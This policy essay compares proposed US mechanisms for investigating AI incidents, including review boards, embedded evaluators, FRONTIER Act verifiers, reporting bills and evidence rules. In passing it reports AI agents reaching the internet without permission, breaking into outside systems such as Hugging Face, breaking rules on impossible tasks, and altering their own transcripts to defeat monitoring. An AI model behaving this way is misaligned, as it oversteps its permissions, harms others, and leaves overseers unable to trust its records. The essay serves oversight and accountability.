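The United States has already tried a review board for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up the following year. Its part-time members were government officials and experts from private companies. It had no power to compel evidence.

The board still produced one notably frank report. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from breaking into its email service, and it called the company's security culture inadequate. The outside inquiry at OpenAI could not make that kind of organisational finding.

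Its weakness was that the government controlled it. Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal agencies. The board instead reviewed a flaw in widely used software, and never reported on SolarWinds. In April 2023 DHS drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, which would have given the board a basis in law but kept it inside the department. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs examined the board's record in January 2024 at a hearing titled *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, but Congress did not pass a law to secure the board's future.

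In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of DHS's advisory committees, including those on this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators later asked the department to bring the board back, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

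A board created by statute would be harder to abolish, and Markey's five-year terms would give its members some protection. But NTSB members have fixed terms too, and President Trump dismissed one, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Fixed terms protect investigators only as far as the courts let Congress limit the president's power to remove them.

Private members pose a different problem because they may have to judge a competitor or their own employer. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create an AI Risk Board at NIST that includes experts from AI developers. They would have to disclose their financial ties and could not take part in decisions that would directly benefit their employers. Those rules may be enough for this board, which would mainly write best practices. They would work less well for accident investigations, since a few developers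 employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

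In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

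Both arrangements go well beyond earlier practice. OpenAI has supported outside tests since GPT-4, but mostly of what a model could do before release, according to *Strengthening safety with external testing*. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports earlier in 2026, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An outside reviewer in that position has to know what to ask, while an evaluator who works in the building may notice something nobody would have thought to ask about, such as a message board for agents.

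Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work permanently inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but less authority, because bank examiners work for the government and banks cannot send them away. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to renew its agreements, though ending one after an unwelcome report would attract attention.

Evaluators also have few alternatives to cooperating with developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of GPT-5 and several Claude models as partnerships with the developers. METR was able to assess models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement because anyone can download them. It takes no payment for this work, but it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for access. Because METR works with both companies, a blind spot in its methods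 could go unnoticed at both.

### Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to undergo outside assessment. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, turning one part of a broader draft into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

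It would apply to a "very large" developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess the developer at least every six months and send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it would correct any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. The department could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident.

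| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Within an agreed scope | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as the assessment reasonably needs them |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for delays | The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days |
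| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow cuts | OpenAI can remove confidential information | The developer must justify cuts, and officials can have them reviewed |
| Ending the arrangement | No law requires Anthropic to continue | No law requires OpenAI to continue | The developer must always have a verifier but chooses which; the department can revoke a licence |

The last row is the main objection to the bill's design. A developer that chooses and pays its verifier can look for a lenient one, and a verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Obernolte and Trahan tried to counter this with two provisions. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent. A public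 body that assigned verifiers to developers would remove the incentive more directly.

The pass mark is a deeper problem. A developer would pass if its safeguards ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose that a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 billion of damage:

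expected damage = 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

On this simple reading, the model passes easily because the benefits are 50 times the expected damage. By contrast, AASHTO limits a critical bridge's chance of collapse to 1 in 10,000 each year, however much traffic the bridge carries. The Commerce Department could adopt a stricter interpretation, and deaths are harder to weigh against profits than property damage is. But each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

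### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators learn a lot from a company's own staff, who know which records exist. In late September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding". Two days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to a critical commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

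OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to the Associated Press, the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute the company's account and say they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had exceeded their job mandates. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

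OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, and the researchers have an interest in their own version, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Koch and the co-authors are not neutral either, since they help people in AI companies speak out. Whoever is right, a company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, but if staff cannot tell what they may give an evaluator, their safest choice is to say nothing.

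California's SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. Lawmakers could add evaluators to the law, or companies could agree in writing which subjects staff may discuss with them. A subpoena would go further, because answers an engineer is required to give an investigator are harder to punish as a breach of trust than voluntary disclosures.

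### Bills on reporting incidents

Several bills would create the federal duty to report that the United States lacks.

| Bill | What developers would report | Deadline | Recipient | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days | Commerce Department | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Commerce Department | Yes |
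| Secure AI Development Act | Confirmed or suspected safety and security incidents | None | NIST | No |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Vulnerabilities in models | None | A federal programme | No |

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first of these on 25 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Commerce Department would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities as well as accidents, so officials could learn of a hazard before it caused harm. Moran also sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a Democrat. That bill would combine incident reporting with letting DHS order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's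 *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would fix an important fault in the state laws. In California, a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured. Obernolte and Trahan took much of California's definition but left out that condition, so any loss of control of an advanced model would count. The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack and perhaps some of the warnings in May and June, although it does not define "loss of control". The 72 hours begin only when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so the deadline would not shorten the weeks that can pass before anyone notices, as with the Medicare breach in Australia.

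Warner's definition is broader still, covering any event that materially increases the risk of endangering life, health, property or the environment, including near misses, but reporting would be voluntary. His bill would also have NIST give all reports of the same incident a single identifier, which would prevent the double counting that occurs in databases built from press articles. The bill on flaws, which Rep. Deborah Ross's office announced in *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, would bring AI into the federal system for cataloguing weaknesses in ordinary software.

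A sensible law would require reports of serious incidents and allow voluntary reports of the rest. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers could cover AI agents.

### Sharing between developers

A report to the government may take months to reach another developer, or may never reach one. Developers can share information more directly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models.

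All four developers whose agents entered outside systems in 2026 belong to the forum. OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, two months before the Hugging Face attack became public. A short notice to the other members could have prompted them to check their own test environments. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one, because members exchange this information privately. Developers outside the forum, including the Chinese ones, would not have received a notice.

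Rivals that exchange information also risk breaking competition law or giving evidence to people who might sue them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, and a House draft on AI would renew it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But Congress wrote the act with human attackers in mind. A developer's discovery that its own model breaks rules when a task is impossible may not count as threat information, so Congress would need to extend the protection explicitly.

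Trout and colleagues suggest two models for collecting cases that companies would rather not publish. One is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. They would place an AI version at NIST, which, like NASA, has no power to punish anyone.

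The other is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on patients who had come to harm. Trout and colleagues credit it with best practices that helped to sharply reduce deaths. It succeeded where the University of Maryland's collection of building failures struggled, likely in part because the claims were already closed, so insurers could share the files without the risk of helping the other side in a lawsuit.

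Anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI than in aviation or building. CROSS can hide one engineering firm among thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual training method could identify the developer. An AI scheme would have to publish less detail, or wait until several developers had reported the same problem and describe their reports together.

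### Secrets, privacy and security

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. A training method may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a full account of a break-in can help the next attacker. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could remove such material from the public report, but officials could see the full version and decide whether the cuts were too broad. That is better than OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood, in which the company decided what was confidential. The NTSB has a similar compromise for cockpit recordings. It is not allowed to release them, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript.

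A law could require developers to keep all logs from security tests, since these contain little information about customers. Logs from ordinary use raise more privacy concerns. For example, the logs of an agent that manages someone's email contain messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. A developer could delete these logs on a normal schedule, preserve the relevant ones when an incident occurs, and let investigators read them on its premises without taking copies.

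The fear of lawsuits is harder to remove without excusing negligence. If a company escaped liability for anything it reported, it could avoid being sued for negligence simply by reporting it. The rule for NTSB reports is narrower and keeps only the board's conclusions out of a damages suit. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect the verifiers, who could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This would make verifiers easier to recruit, but it would leave action against their licences as the main penalty for careless work.

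### Evidence to keep and questions to ask

An investigation is limited by the records that survive. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it erased the messages that agents had left there. Arnold and Llerena point out that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to preserve the agents' logs, instructions and permissions, the exact model version, and its training records.

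Storage is not a serious obstacle. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, and that investigators need 1,200 transcripts of three million tokens at about four bytes a token:

model: 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

transcripts: 1,200 × 3,000,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 14 gigabytes

Both would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Training data takes far more space. Thieves might want a preserved copy of a dangerous model, so the developer would have to guard it. The FRONTIER Act's five-year record-keeping duty covers assessment reports and their supporting material, which may not include any of this evidence.

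Investigators also need a minimum set of questions, so that the company under investigation cannot leave out the awkward ones. The Hugging Face case suggests six questions.

| Question | Who has answered it for the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and which limits did they cross? | METR and Redwood, Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| What had people told the agents to do, and what access did they have? | METR and Redwood, in part |
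| Why did the agents behave this way? | METR and Redwood for their reasoning; only OpenAI for their training |
| Which safeguards should have stopped them? | Only OpenAI |
| Who knew about earlier warnings, and what did they decide? | Nobody in full |
| Which other systems have the same weakness? | Nobody |

The first three questions mostly concern the model, and the next two concern the organisation. Answering the last turns an explanation into a general rule, but it is the hardest for a single company to answer. After the Key Bridge collapse, the NTSB could look for other exposed bridges because it had records of bridges and shipping. An AI investigator would need the power to ask other developers whether they connect test agents to shared services, and to have them repeat METR's proposed tests on their own models.

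For findings about an organisation, an inspector can check a remedy such as Singh's written record of the reasons for allowing a restart. The investigator would then have to publish each recommendation with the responsible body's name and a deadline for its reply.

Insurers could demand some of this without waiting for Congress. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. The requirement would reach the many businesses that use AI agents, but it would do less about incidents inside a large developer, which may never make a claim.

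### Who would write the rules

Markey's bill would create an investigator but no body to write rules. The FRONTIER Act would do nearly the reverse, having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for how developers manage catastrophic risk, after public consultation, and review them at least once a year. But its verifiers would each recommend corrections only to the developer that hired them, so other companies would benefit from the lesson only if the department added it to the requirements. The two bills would work better together, with an independent board sending its findings to a department that had to respond to them.

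The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. For many violations, the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. Building officials have more power to stop a project, because a builder needs their consent before starting and they don't have to prove that disaster is near.

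NIST is the obvious body to write the technical details, but Baird (2026) notes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that it builds consensus standards and does not regulate. It could do for AI what engineering societies do for buildings if Congress or the Commerce Department made its standards compulsory. In October, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to set safety standards and test models more rigorously, including for their ability to escape closed test environments, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

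Private bodies are another possibility. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and its product standards spread because insurers and inspectors asked for them. Trout and colleagues want similar standards for AI agents. Insurers have money at stake, so they have a reason to choose tests that predict losses, but less reason to prevent disasters too large for them to cover.

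Baird would first set up a commission of lawmakers, former officials, developers and independent experts to report within six months on what the government should do. The commission could delay legislation, but she wants Congress to require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews immediately. A group of senators may move faster. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

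### Whether AI changes too fast for codes

Codes work best when a technology is stable, and AI is not. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. The model building codes change every three years. If the trend continued for that long:

36 months / 4 months = 9 doublings

2⁹ = 512

An agent that could work alone for an hour when a committee published its rules could work alone for 512 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks, by the next edition. Investigations would also lag behind the technology. The NTSB took about 15 months to report on the I-35W bridge collapse. In that time, the length of time an agent can work alone would double almost four times, and the model that failed might no longer be in use. Trout and colleagues similarly conclude that insurers' statistics on past losses always lag behind the current technology.

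This is a strong argument against rules that depend on what models can do today. The FRONTIER Act, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing, the Act would not cover those models until Congress changed it.

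Rules about procedure last longer. The requirement to inspect American bridges every two years dates from 1971 and has since applied to designs that nobody had thought of then. Notional removal has remained in use longer than the panel-built towers that prompted it, because an engineer can leave a wall out of any structural calculation. Similarly, an AI developer could keep its logs, limit its agents' network access, and have someone other than the project's leaders approve a restart, whatever kind of model it runs.

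Procedures also go out of date, though more slowly and less visibly. Minnesota's inspectors followed a manual that did not specifically mention the plates that failed. METR thought in early 2026 that routine monitoring would catch misbehaving agents, but by July agents were altering their own transcripts. A rule requiring developers to keep transcripts would still have been useful, but it would have needed an addition about protecting the transcripts from the agents. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by letting the department revoke a verifier's licence when new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete.

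The bill's yearly review would allow three doublings between editions instead of nine, which is still an eightfold change. Urgent recommendations, like the NTSB's on gusset plates, could cover the months between editions. A code for AI would therefore need a few lasting duties in law and a longer list of tests that officials can change quickly. This would give those officials more discretion than building codes usually do.
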